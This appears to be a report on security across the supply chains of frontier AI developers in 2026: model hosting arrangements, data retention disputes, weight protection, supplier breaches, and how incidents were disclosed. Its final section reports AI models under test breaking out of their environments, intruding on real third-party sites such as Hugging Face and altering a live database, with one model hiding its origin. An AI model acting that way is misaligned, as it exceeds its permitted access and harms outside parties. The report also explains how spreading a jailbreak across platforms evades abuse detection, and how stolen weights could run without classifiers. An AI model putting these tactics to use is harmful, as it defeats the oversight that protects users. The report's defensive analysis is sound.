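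On Microsoft Foundry, the company that runs a model depends on the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, according to InfoQ (2026), but Anthropic runs Claude on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* also states that Anthropic runs Claude. Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that processes the data and guarantees the level of service. Before the general release, Microsoft referred a customer to Anthropic for questions about storing Claude's data and screening for harmful content.

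Some European customers care about this difference. InfoQ quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer who expects the Claude arrangement to annoy German companies and finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. InfoQ also notes that Anthropic is subject to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. But Microsoft is a US company too, so having it run the model would not avoid that law.

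It is less clear who runs the model on Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that stored prompts stay within Google Cloud, just as prompts stored on Bedrock stay within AWS. This suggests that Google runs the model, but does not prove it.

Consultancies and defence contractors add another company between the developer and the user. Anthropic's Claude for Government, for example, uses Palantir's federal cloud, and it is unclear which of the two firms can read an official's prompts or suspend an agency's access. OpenAI's published terms for professional services bind the firms that work for OpenAI, but not a consultancy the customer hires.

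In the table, "probably" marks an inference, and "unclear" marks a question that the documentation named above leaves open.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the classifiers | Who sees prompts and logs | Who can suspend a customer | Who handles abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, including through AWS | Anthropic, partly on rented machines | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS sees billing and identity data | Anthropic; AWS could probably block logins | Probably Anthropic |
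| OpenAI's own service | OpenAI, on rented machines | OpenAI | OpenAI; moderation firms see samples of flagged content | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI, with moderation firms |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, in accounts closed to the developer | AWS runs abuse detection; unclear who supplies the live classifiers | AWS, within limits; not the developer | AWS | AWS |
| Foundry, OpenAI's models | Probably Microsoft, which runs them | Microsoft | Microsoft's systems and some staff | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
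| Foundry, Claude | Probably Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft sees identity and infrastructure data | Unclear; probably either | Probably Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Claude | Unclear | Unclear | Stored data stays in Google Cloud; unclear who can read it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Restricted release of Mythos models | Depends on the platform | No cyber classifiers on Mythos 5; otherwise unclear | Depends on the platform | Anthropic approves partners | Unclear |
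| Consultancies and defence contractors | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### One harmful request, by two routes

Suppose an attacker wants Claude Fable 5 to help with a cyberattack and tries best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through.

On Anthropic's own service, the attempt would go roughly like this.

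1. The attacker logs in to an account that Anthropic manages.
2. Classifiers check each prompt and answer as it passes, and block most of them.
3. Anthropic stores the prompts and answers for 30 days. Its automated systems can then look at them together and notice 300 near-identical requests, even if each one looked harmless.
4. If those systems flag the traffic, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.
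5. Anthropic can close the account and look for the same pattern in others.

On Bedrock, the same attempt goes through Amazon.

1. The attacker logs in to an AWS account, or uses an app built by a company that has one. In the second case AWS may know the company but not the person.
2. Classifiers check the request. Anthropic says that its classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, but since its staff can't enter Bedrock's machines, AWS probably operates them there.
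3. AWS stores the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and searches them automatically for abuse.
4. AWS staff may read what a classifier flagged. They don't pass the stored data to Anthropic.
5. AWS can email the account holder to ask for an explanation, and can suspend an account that breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

Steps 3 to 5 follow the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The process looks sound for a single account, but it can fail in several ways that don't affect Anthropic's own service, or affect it less.

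The first weakness is that nobody sees the whole of an attack spread across platforms. If each platform raises an alarm at 150 near-identical requests, an attacker can send 300 without setting one off by sending 100 through each of three platforms. Anthropic could catch this if each host sent it a summary, such as a fingerprint of each flagged prompt, without the customer's text. The published documentation doesn't mention such an exchange.

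Anthropic may also never learn which method worked. AWS can suspend the customer, but only Anthropic can retrain the model or fix its classifiers. If AWS doesn't tell Anthropic about the method, the next attacker can use it on every platform.

For most OpenAI models, Bedrock stores only the traffic that a classifier flagged. This is better for customers' privacy, but the classifier is least likely to flag a jailbreak that works. AWS might therefore keep an attacker's failed attempts and delete the successful one, which an investigator would most want to read.

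Some customers also have no stored traffic to search for signs of misuse. Eligible Bedrock customers can ask AWS to store nothing from OpenAI's models, and Microsoft lets large managed customers apply to change its abuse monitoring on the models it sells directly. A bank with its own security team is unlikely to be planning an attack, but anyone who steals the bank's credentials gets the same exemption.

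### The dispute over stored prompts

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day data storage on every platform for its most capable models. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with Amazon, but AWS told customers in its first notice that the stored data would leave its security boundary. TomAnthony quoted the notice in a technology forum post, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, which drew a long discussion.

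The research firm Securosis criticised AWS for releasing the models and the new setting together without warning. One command switched on data sharing for a whole account, so one team that wanted the new model could change the terms for every other team using that account. Securosis also doubted that Anthropic could protect customers' data from the US government.

By November, both companies stated in their documentation that AWS keeps the stored data. That answers much of the criticism, but it also means Anthropic now sees less of the misuse the policy was meant to reveal.

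Anthropic's next response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search that data for misuse and stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that warnings go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. The Stack reported that OpenAI had described similar technology a day before Anthropic's plans emerged.

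Sending warnings of misuse to the customer should work well when a dishonest employee or an outside thief misuses the customer's account, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what normal use looks like. It would fail if the customer were the attacker, so Anthropic has to be careful about which customers it accepts. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse, but it may not learn of misuse that the customer conceals.

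Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no storage of their traffic. On Bedrock, this exemption runs to 31 December 2026. The classifiers still check each request, but Anthropic can't search these customers' traffic for attacks spread over many requests.

### Protecting weights on someone else's machines

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study to which Irregular contributed, sets out the best-known scale for judging how well a company protects its weights. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

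| RAND level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Developers have since tightened their security in stages. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter standard, ASL-3, which included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold model weights. In April 2026 the company put security ahead of its other work, including research where necessary, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. When Anthropic described these changes in August, it didn't say which RAND security level they met,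 so outsiders can't tell which attackers it now expects to stop.

Four kinds of protection matter most on rented machines.

A developer can encrypt a model's weights while they are in storage or moving between data centres. But a processor can only compute with decrypted weights, so whoever controls a running machine may be able to copy them from its memory.

**Confidential computing** is meant to close that gap by keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only in a protected area of the processor that the machine's administrator can't read. Before the developer releases the decryption key, the processor sends a signed statement of which software it is running, and the developer withholds the key if anything has changed. The developer still has to trust the chipmaker, and anyone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it. It is unclear whether Amazon,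 Microsoft or Google protects frontier weights this way.

**Limits on outbound traffic** can slow the theft of a model's weights without slowing its answers, because the weights are much larger. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. A thief who can send a gigabyte a second needs 33 minutes to copy them. If 10,000 people are reading answers at about 200 bytes a second each, the answers take up only 2 megabytes a second. If outbound traffic were capped at 4 megabytes a second, the thief could use only the remaining 2 and would need nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

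**Limiting administrators' access** reduces the number of people who could steal the weights or be tricked into helping. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also requires its internal services to prove their identity before they communicate, so a thief who controls one service can't simply impersonate another.

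When a developer rents machines and runs the model itself, it can apply most of these measures. On Bedrock, it has to rely on Amazon to apply them, since Amazon owns the accounts that hold the copies. AWS describes its security as "zero operator access", apart from the abuse checks, but an outsider can't verify this from the documentation. Some of these platforms let customers hold their own encryption keys, but those keys protect the customer's data, not the model's weights.

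Selling a model through several hosts also creates more copies to protect, and each copy makes a leak more likely. The model is only as secure as it is at the weakest host, because a thief can choose which host to attack.

Protecting model weights from theft matters more for Anthropic than its list of restricted models suggests. Mythos 5 is limited to approved partners, but Fable 5, which is sold on three cloud platforms, uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards, including classifiers. Restricting Mythos 5 controls who can use the model without those safeguards. However, a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 could run them without the classifiers and have much the same model as Mythos 5.

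### Restricted release to approved partners

Anthropic has released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 only to approved partners. The financial technology company FIS, for example, has tested Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards, so preventing misuse depends largely on how Anthropic chooses its partners and what they do.

Anthropic has published only some of its conditions. Partners need its approval, and by default it requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days. The temporary exemption from storage covers the Fable models but not Mythos. It is less clear what happens to the stored data on Bedrock, because AWS's abuse-detection page describes monitoring of Fable 5 and 5.1 but doesn't mention Mythos.

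The containment practices that Anthropic published on 31 August are for partners that run hacking tests, not for a bank that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own software. Anthropic promised "companion practices" for partners with access to Mythos 5 and said it would share more soon. In late November, its *Covered Models* page listed the new Mythos 5.2 and described storage, review and eligibility, but not how a partner must contain or monitor the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic has given partners the companion practices privately.

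Rules for using Mythos 5 on live systems would have to differ from the rules for tests, because a partner that uses the model to defend those systems can't put it in a sealed sandbox. The partner can instead limit the model's connections to addresses the partner owns, have a person approve any action that changes a live system, and give each employee a separate key. Separate keys matter because the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April began with someone at an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic could also ask partners to report any action outside the agreed scope.

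Anthropic can at least cut off access quickly. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive, according to InfoQ (2026). The two companies divide control on Bedrock, since Anthropic decided to end access but AWS had to carry out the decision.

### What the keys at Fireworks AI opened

Fireworks AI rents out computing power and access to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Attackers broke into the company in October 2026. No frontier developer is known to have lost weights in the breach, but it shows how much a thief can reach through a hosting firm.

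*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' own notices. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials to read settings in which customers had stored API keys and other secrets. At first it reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it said the breach had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights.

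In a second intrusion on 24 October, the attackers got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. That company was a fourth party to Fireworks' customers. Fireworks has not explained how the first credentials were compromised. It believes the attackers wanted to sell stolen access to AI models.

Uber had built cloud storage for Fireworks. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the breach, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read drivers' personal details and licence numbers stored there. Uber learned of this on 9 October, cut the connection and later notified 149,346 people. Uber's alerts for unauthorised access didn't go off because the credentials were genuine, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. An alert on unusually large downloads might have worked, since it would not depend on whose credentials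 the thief used.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort the questions people asked its AI assistant. Attackers who hacked Fireworks obtained transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, according to Notion's announcement as reported in UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Most transcripts had no names attached, but they contained whatever users had typed, which could include passwords.

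The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key that could only read files. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how an attacker who started with that key reached Cursor's users.

1. The key opened a store of recorded coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed.
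2. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's online business tools, which held old code, support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace.
4. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their computers.

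Cursor told CNA that the last step would have failed on most computers because it needed administrator rights (*Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*). Still, a read-only key led to an attack on thousands of people who had probably never heard of Fireworks. The tampered software had Anthropic's name on it, although there is no report of a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

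All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David notes that none of the statements confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. Either way, a client should give its host only the data the job needs, remove credentials from that data before sharing it, and issue keys that expire and each give access to only one resource. Fireworks has since replaced its credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its logging, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*.

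Stolen keys are a problem for frontier developers as well, because their customers often store keys to the developers' models with other firms. SecurityWeek reported a breach in May 2026 at Braintrust, an AI software supplier that stored such keys for clients. At least one client was affected, and three more saw suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. When a thief uses a valid key, the activity looks to the developer like heavy use by a customer. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* cites Google's finding that one group of such thieves cost its victims more than $100,000.

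### Hosts as investors, competitors and customers

Cursor and Notion stopped using Fireworks to run models soon after the breach. They could leave because other firms also host open models. A frontier developer has fewer hosts to choose from, and its host may also be its investor and competitor. By the end of 2025, Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI. All three investors also develop their own AI models.

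A host that has invested in a developer has a reason to protect the model's weights, since a theft would reduce the value of its stake. It also has a reason to maintain revenue, which could make it slower to suspend a large customer. A host that runs a rival's model can learn how fast demand for the model is growing and which customers use it, even if its staff never read a prompt. The contracts may forbid the host from using this information to help its own products, but they are unpublished.

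The host also influences how a developer reaches its customers. Amazon sets the access criteria for each Claude model on Bedrock and decides when new features arrive there. On Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs, new features typically arrive the day they are released. A developer that relied only on Bedrock would have no quick way around a technical or commercial delay.

Developers have some power over hosts too. Anthropic set the same minimum data retention period on the platforms of three much larger companies, and all three offer the models on those terms. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was selling the same model to its customers at the time. Microsoft was entitled to be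 more cautious about its own data than its customers were about theirs, but they had good reason to ask what its lawyers had found.

A developer can limit its dependence on its hosts by also running a service itself. Claude Platform on AWS has separate computing capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service, so a customer can switch if one of them fails. But two of these services use Amazon's machines, and a failure of those machines could stop both. To be truly independent of one cloud company, a developer needs to use a second, which means keeping the weights on another set of machines.

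## Support, analytics and software suppliers

Many suppliers never handle a model but do other work, such as counting visits to a website, running a help forum, or writing a small piece of code that thousands of companies use. A failure at one of them can still expose a developer's customers, employees or internal systems. Four well-documented cases involve OpenAI's suppliers, but they don't show that those suppliers are worse than other developers', because OpenAI published notices about most of the cases.

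### What Mixpanel held

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used the website where customers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported customer data. The attack began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attacker may have taken names, email addresses, rough locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs.

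The stolen data is mainly useful for phishing. Someone who knows a customer's name, email address and OpenAI user ID can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI asking for the customer's API key, which the original breach did not expose.

OpenAI at first described the victims of the incident as API users. On 19 December, it added that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website, and said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else. Still, the correction shows how easily a company can give an incomplete account of where an analytics tool collects data.

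OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using the firm. It also began wider security reviews of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for them. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the theft. OpenAI hasn't said when Mixpanel first warned it, so it's unclear whether Mixpanel met the 48-hour deadline in OpenAI's general supplier terms.

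OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel a random number for each person instead of names and email addresses, and keeping the list that matched numbers to names. An analytics firm needs to tell visitors apart to count how many people use a page, but it rarely needs their names or email addresses. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers, which makes it a worthwhile target for attackers even if it holds little data about each customer.

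### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

The second case exposed much more, although the supplier's job was just as modest. Discourse makes forum software and hosts OpenAI's community forum, which had celebrated a million members by the end of June 2026. On 25 July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron took control of the forum and used it to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India.

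Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes a route through shared sign-in, which lets people use one account for several services. It gives enough detail to follow the chain of trust.

1. A forum member clicks "Sign in with OpenAI" and goes to OpenAI's own login page, so the forum never sees the password.
2. OpenAI checks who the member is and gives the forum a token, a string that vouches for them.
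3. The forum needs the token only to learn who the member is. But anyone who controlled the forum could also take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of members who logged in. (Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.)
4. Members can connect those accounts to other services, including Slack, email and GitHub, a site where companies store code. Whoever controls the account can use these connections too.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub account. The researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal code repository, to prove that they could reach it, and then stopped. They say they did not look at any internal code. Less than 72 hours earlier, they had begun examining how the forum handles images.

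Hacktron blames the wider access on OpenAI's sign-in system, not on Discourse. It says a breach of any other service that used the same sign-in would have had the same result. OpenAI's response fits this explanation. Its spokesperson said it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected ones, according to CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*. Hacktron offers security help to companies, so it benefits from a dramatic story, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it within about 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward.

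OpenAI also pointed out that its reward programme for outside researchers had excluded the forum because Discourse hosts it. The exclusion is sensible, since OpenAI can't authorise outsiders to attack another company's servers, but it means that researchers who follow the rules won't find this kind of weakness. A developer can still test for it by assuming that the supplier has already been compromised. It can give its own testers the tokens the forum holds and ask them to find out what those tokens give access to, without touching Discourse's servers.

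### The suppliers behind the forum

The flaw that let Hacktron into the forum was in libheif, a library that reads image files. Discourse had built its software on Debian, a free version of Linux, and Debian supplied an outdated copy of libheif. OpenAI dealt with Discourse but probably had no contract with the people behind Debian or libheif, who were fourth parties or more distant suppliers.

The developers of libheif had already corrected the faulty code. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the public warning about the flaw to 19 May 2026. Hacktron says that the developers corrected the code the year before but that nobody labelled the change as a security fix, which may be why Debian missed it. On either account, the fix existed for at least two months without reaching OpenAI's forum.

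Such delays are becoming more dangerous because AI makes it cheaper to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Hacktron, which used Anthropic's Claude models, says one released on 24 July produced a working attack on a test machine within three hours. Its wider project, which also covered Slack and Meta, took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI use. Of the companies it tested, Hacktron believes only Shopify noticed. This is the firm's own account. Its researchers were also skilled, so a beginner with the same models might not have succeeded.

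OpenAI could not have relied on an outside security test of Discourse to catch the sign-in weakness. Schellman's *CDCK 2025 Security Assessment* (2025), which Discourse published, describes a test of two web applications set up for the purpose, using five accounts. Such a test can find faults in the forum software, but OpenAI's settings determine what a forum token can access at OpenAI.

### Software without a contract

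A contractor signs terms, gives the developer a named contact, and may agree to audits. Commercial software also comes with a contract, but usually on the seller's standard terms. For a free library, the developer may have no contract, no named contact and no right to audit anyone. Volunteers who publish free code have not agreed to warn users such as OpenAI of problems within a fixed time, such as 48 hours.

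One such library is Axios, which programs use to send requests over the internet. On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised it and published a malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran this version. The process had access to the certificate that proves OpenAI's Mac apps are genuine. An attacker who stole the certificate could have made malicious software look like ChatGPT.

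OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably didn't get the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It traced the incident to its own configuration, which used a label that can point to different code over time instead of one exact version, and set no minimum waiting period for new packages. A wait gives others time to discover a malicious release. The tampered versions of LiteLLM, for example, were online for only about 40 minutes, so a one-day wait would have avoided them.

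But waiting also delays security fixes, and the forum was vulnerable because a fix arrived too late. A developer therefore needs to let routine updates wait several days but have a person check and install urgent security fixes within hours. This works only if someone recognises that a fix is urgent, which is hard when the library's makers don't label it.

Paid software can also fail. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog, so that models under test could install software without full internet access (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory let the models reach the internet before the Hugging Face break-in.

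Whoever hosts the software has to patch it. JFrog's cloud customers were already protected when it announced its fixes, but companies that ran their own copies had to install an update (The Hacker News, *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The same was true for Discourse's customers. A developer that hosts software itself keeps more control over its data and network, but it also has to keep up with every security warning. By late September, attackers had compromised another self-hosted copy of Artifactory, at OpenInfra Europe (Zorz, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*, 2026).

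A developer without a named contact at a supplier can still report a flaw. OpenAI says in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) that it prefers to use the supplier's security email address or a private report on GitHub, and that it generally follows the recipient's procedure. It also checks whether it uses the affected product itself. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI finds. For flaws that others find, a developer has to watch public warnings and know which of its systems contain the affected code.

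### Five steps, applied to the forum

The steps below are recommendations based on these four cases and do not describe any developer's published procedure.

The first step is to list both what each supplier holds and what it can access. Many supplier reviews concentrate on what suppliers hold. The entries below are partly inference.

| Supplier or product | What it held | What its failure could reach |
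|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Names, email addresses, IDs, browser details | Nothing outside Mixpanel, as far as OpenAI found |
| Discourse | Forum accounts and login tokens | Members' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and any services connected to them |
| Axios library | No OpenAI data | The certificate for OpenAI's Mac apps |
| Artifactory | Copies of software packages | The open internet and parts of OpenAI's research network |

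The Axios library came closer to causing serious damage than Mixpanel did, even though a developer that ranked these suppliers only by the personal data they held would put Mixpanel near the top and Axios at the bottom.

The developer also has to identify fourth parties, which are its suppliers' own suppliers. For a service, it can ask who hosts the supplier's systems and who else handles the data. For software, it can ask for a bill of materials, a list of the product's components. It can inspect open-source software without anyone's permission. Hacktron found the missing fixes by having an AI model examine the software package that Discourse distributes, and OpenAI could have done the same.

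No developer can map its whole supply chain. If each of 20 suppliers relies on 20 others, and each of those on 20 more, the third level has 8,000 links. It makes sense to follow the chain only where a failure could affect something important. The forum would have met that test, but only if someone had first noticed what its tokens gave access to.

Sending suppliers less data would have helped most with Mixpanel. A forum needs a username and a way to contact the member, but it doesn't need to know which other OpenAI products the member uses. Sending less would not have stopped Hacktron, because the tokens mattered more than the forum's data.

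**3. Separate sign-in systems.** OpenAI could have given the forum its own passwords, so that someone who took control of the forum could not access anything else. But people reuse passwords, and the forum would then have held a million of them. For the public, keeping the shared login and limiting what the tokens allow is probably safer. Employees' accounts can lead to internal code, so employees should post on the forum from an account with no connection to company systems, and their work accounts should accept only the company's internal login.

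**4. Limits on each credential.** A forum token should confirm a person's identity without granting access to anything else. OpenAI's fix moved in this direction. Connections to services such as GitHub need their own limits, so that an employee's Codex account can reach only the code it needs. The developer can also require a hardware key before Codex proposes a change requested from an unfamiliar device.

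Shorter token lifetimes also help, but less than narrow permissions. Suppose that people log in to the forum 24,000 times a day and each login creates one token. A thief who copies every working token gets 720,000 if tokens last 30 days, but only about 1,000 if they last an hour. Even with short lifetimes, though, a thief who stays in control of the forum can collect new tokens as people log in.

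**5. The developer should rehearse cutting the supplier off.** It should cancel every forum token on a day of its choosing and check that the old ones no longer work anywhere. The test should include ChatGPT and Codex sessions opened with those tokens, because cancelling a token doesn't always end a session already under way. At least one rehearsal should take place on a weekend. Hacktron's report arrived on a Saturday, and each hour of OpenAI's 14-hour response would have mattered if the intruders had been criminals.

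Rehearsing a cut-off also shows what it would disrupt. A developer can take a forum offline for a few days without much harm. OpenAI seems to have done so, since a notice on its forum dated 27 July announced that the forum was "back". The Mac certificate was harder to cancel. OpenAI stopped Apple from approving new software under the old certificate, but gave users about a month to update before fully revoking it, because immediate revocation might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps.

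## Detecting and reporting incidents across companies

A developer can cut off a failing supplier only after someone tells it that something has gone wrong. In the 2026 cases, firms usually told each other about break-ins within days of discovering them, but most of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for weeks or months.

### When each firm knew

Most of the dates below come from the firms' own statements. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* gives the start date of Meta's case, and a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) gives the date Meta publicly disclosed it. The Hugging Face dates come from the blog onyxdigital. The "late July" entries are based on what Irregular told the press in September, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

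| Case | Began | Who noticed | Other firm told | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models | July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | By Hugging Face's public notice | Found it themselves | 16 July; OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic at Irregular, first three incidents | April (earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | Irregular, 27 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
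| Anthropic at Irregular, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | Not published | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Unclear | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI, 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta at Irregular | Early July | Irregular, by late July | Meta, late July | By mid-August, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google at Irregular | May | Irregular, by late July | Google, late July | By 18 September | 18 September |
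| UK AISI | 25 July | UK AISI, 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August; Anthropic, not published | Before publication | By 4 August |

Constantin dates all the Irregular cases to May, which conflicts with Anthropic's dates and with the date reported for Meta. The calculated delays are as follows.

| Case | From start to detection | From detection to telling the other firm | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
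| Anthropic, first three | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days after detection |
| Anthropic, fourth | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | 9 to 39 days after detection |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Unknown | At most 2 days after Anthropic alerted Irregular | 6 days after OpenAI heard |
| Meta | 2 to 4 weeks | At most 4 days after Anthropic alerted Irregular | 5 to 9 days after Meta heard |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | At most 4 days after Anthropic alerted Irregular | About 7 weeks after Google heard |
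| UK AISI | 3 days | 6 days (OpenAI) | 7 days after detection |

Anthropic's earliest April intrusion went unnoticed for more than 90% of the time between the break-in and the public announcement, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference.

Deadlines would have mattered more at UK AISI, which told OpenAI about the incident six days after detecting it and the day before the case became public. The institute may have had a good reason to wait, since the first bad run its staff found involved Anthropic's model and they spent the following days going through all 122 runs. But an incomplete warning on 28 July would have taken little effort, and OpenAI could have started checking its other tests.

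### Who noticed, and why others then looked

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Irregular says the site whose name matched its fictional company lacked several common security practices. A model looking for a way in will tend to find the weakest systems, whose owners are also the least likely to notice an intruder.

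Better-protected outsiders did notice attacks, but they could not easily tell who was responsible. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion on its systems, and PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model had carried it out, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the model was its own. A testing firm could register its outgoing network addresses under its own name, with a phone number that someone always answers. A victim who looked up the address in its logs would then know whom to call, unless the model had hidden its origin, as one did at UK AISI.

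Most of the Irregular cases were discovered because OpenAI disclosed a different incident, involving Hugging Face, on 21 July. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real site.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the January case, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for METR. METR also looked at its own tests, and said in a security update that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). It promised more detail.

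Warnings from other clients can make a developer much more likely to learn about a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers share a faulty test environment, and that each has six bad runs and reads a random 1% of its transcripts. Each developer has about a 6% chance of reading at least one bad run. If any developer that finds one warns the rest, each developer's chance of learning about the fault rises to about 21%.

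Irregular was best placed to make that connection because it could see all its clients' tests. OpenAI and Meta each learned of their own case from Irregular. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other developers, but each client could investigate only its own model. Meta's security team, for example, reviewed more than 10,000 records of what its unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 had done and found that the model had changed a real website's database, EconoTimes reports.

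The public therefore heard about one faulty test environment in four separate announcements over seven weeks. Constantin argues that this affected how people understood the events. Four developers losing control of four models suggests a problem with the models, while a single faulty environment suggests a problem with how developers manage a supplier. Anthropic's September assessment showed some of both problems.

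### Confidentiality and warning others

Irregular published its account on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It had waited for its customers to comment first "out of respect for their respective processes". A week earlier, its spokesperson had declined to tell Martin about other clients. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

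A testing firm has good reasons to keep a client's name confidential. Naming the client can reveal that it has an unreleased model in testing. It would probably also breach the contract, and clients may share less with a supplier they expect to expose them. An early announcement can draw attackers to a victim that hasn't yet repaired its system. And by late July, Irregular had told the developers concerned, who needed to know first.

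Critics object mainly to how little the August account contained. Zack Korman, chief executive of the security company Embroidery, called it "full of excuses", The Record reported. Irregular said it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist who had complained of marketing spin, said this was probably true but could mislead, because the companies the models broke into weren't Irregular's customers.

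The Record contrasted the account with UK AISI's technical report, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave detection times. The comparison is mostly fair, but UK AISI is a public body with no clients to protect. Irregular said in its post that affected third parties had been notified, but gave no dates; The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether they knew.

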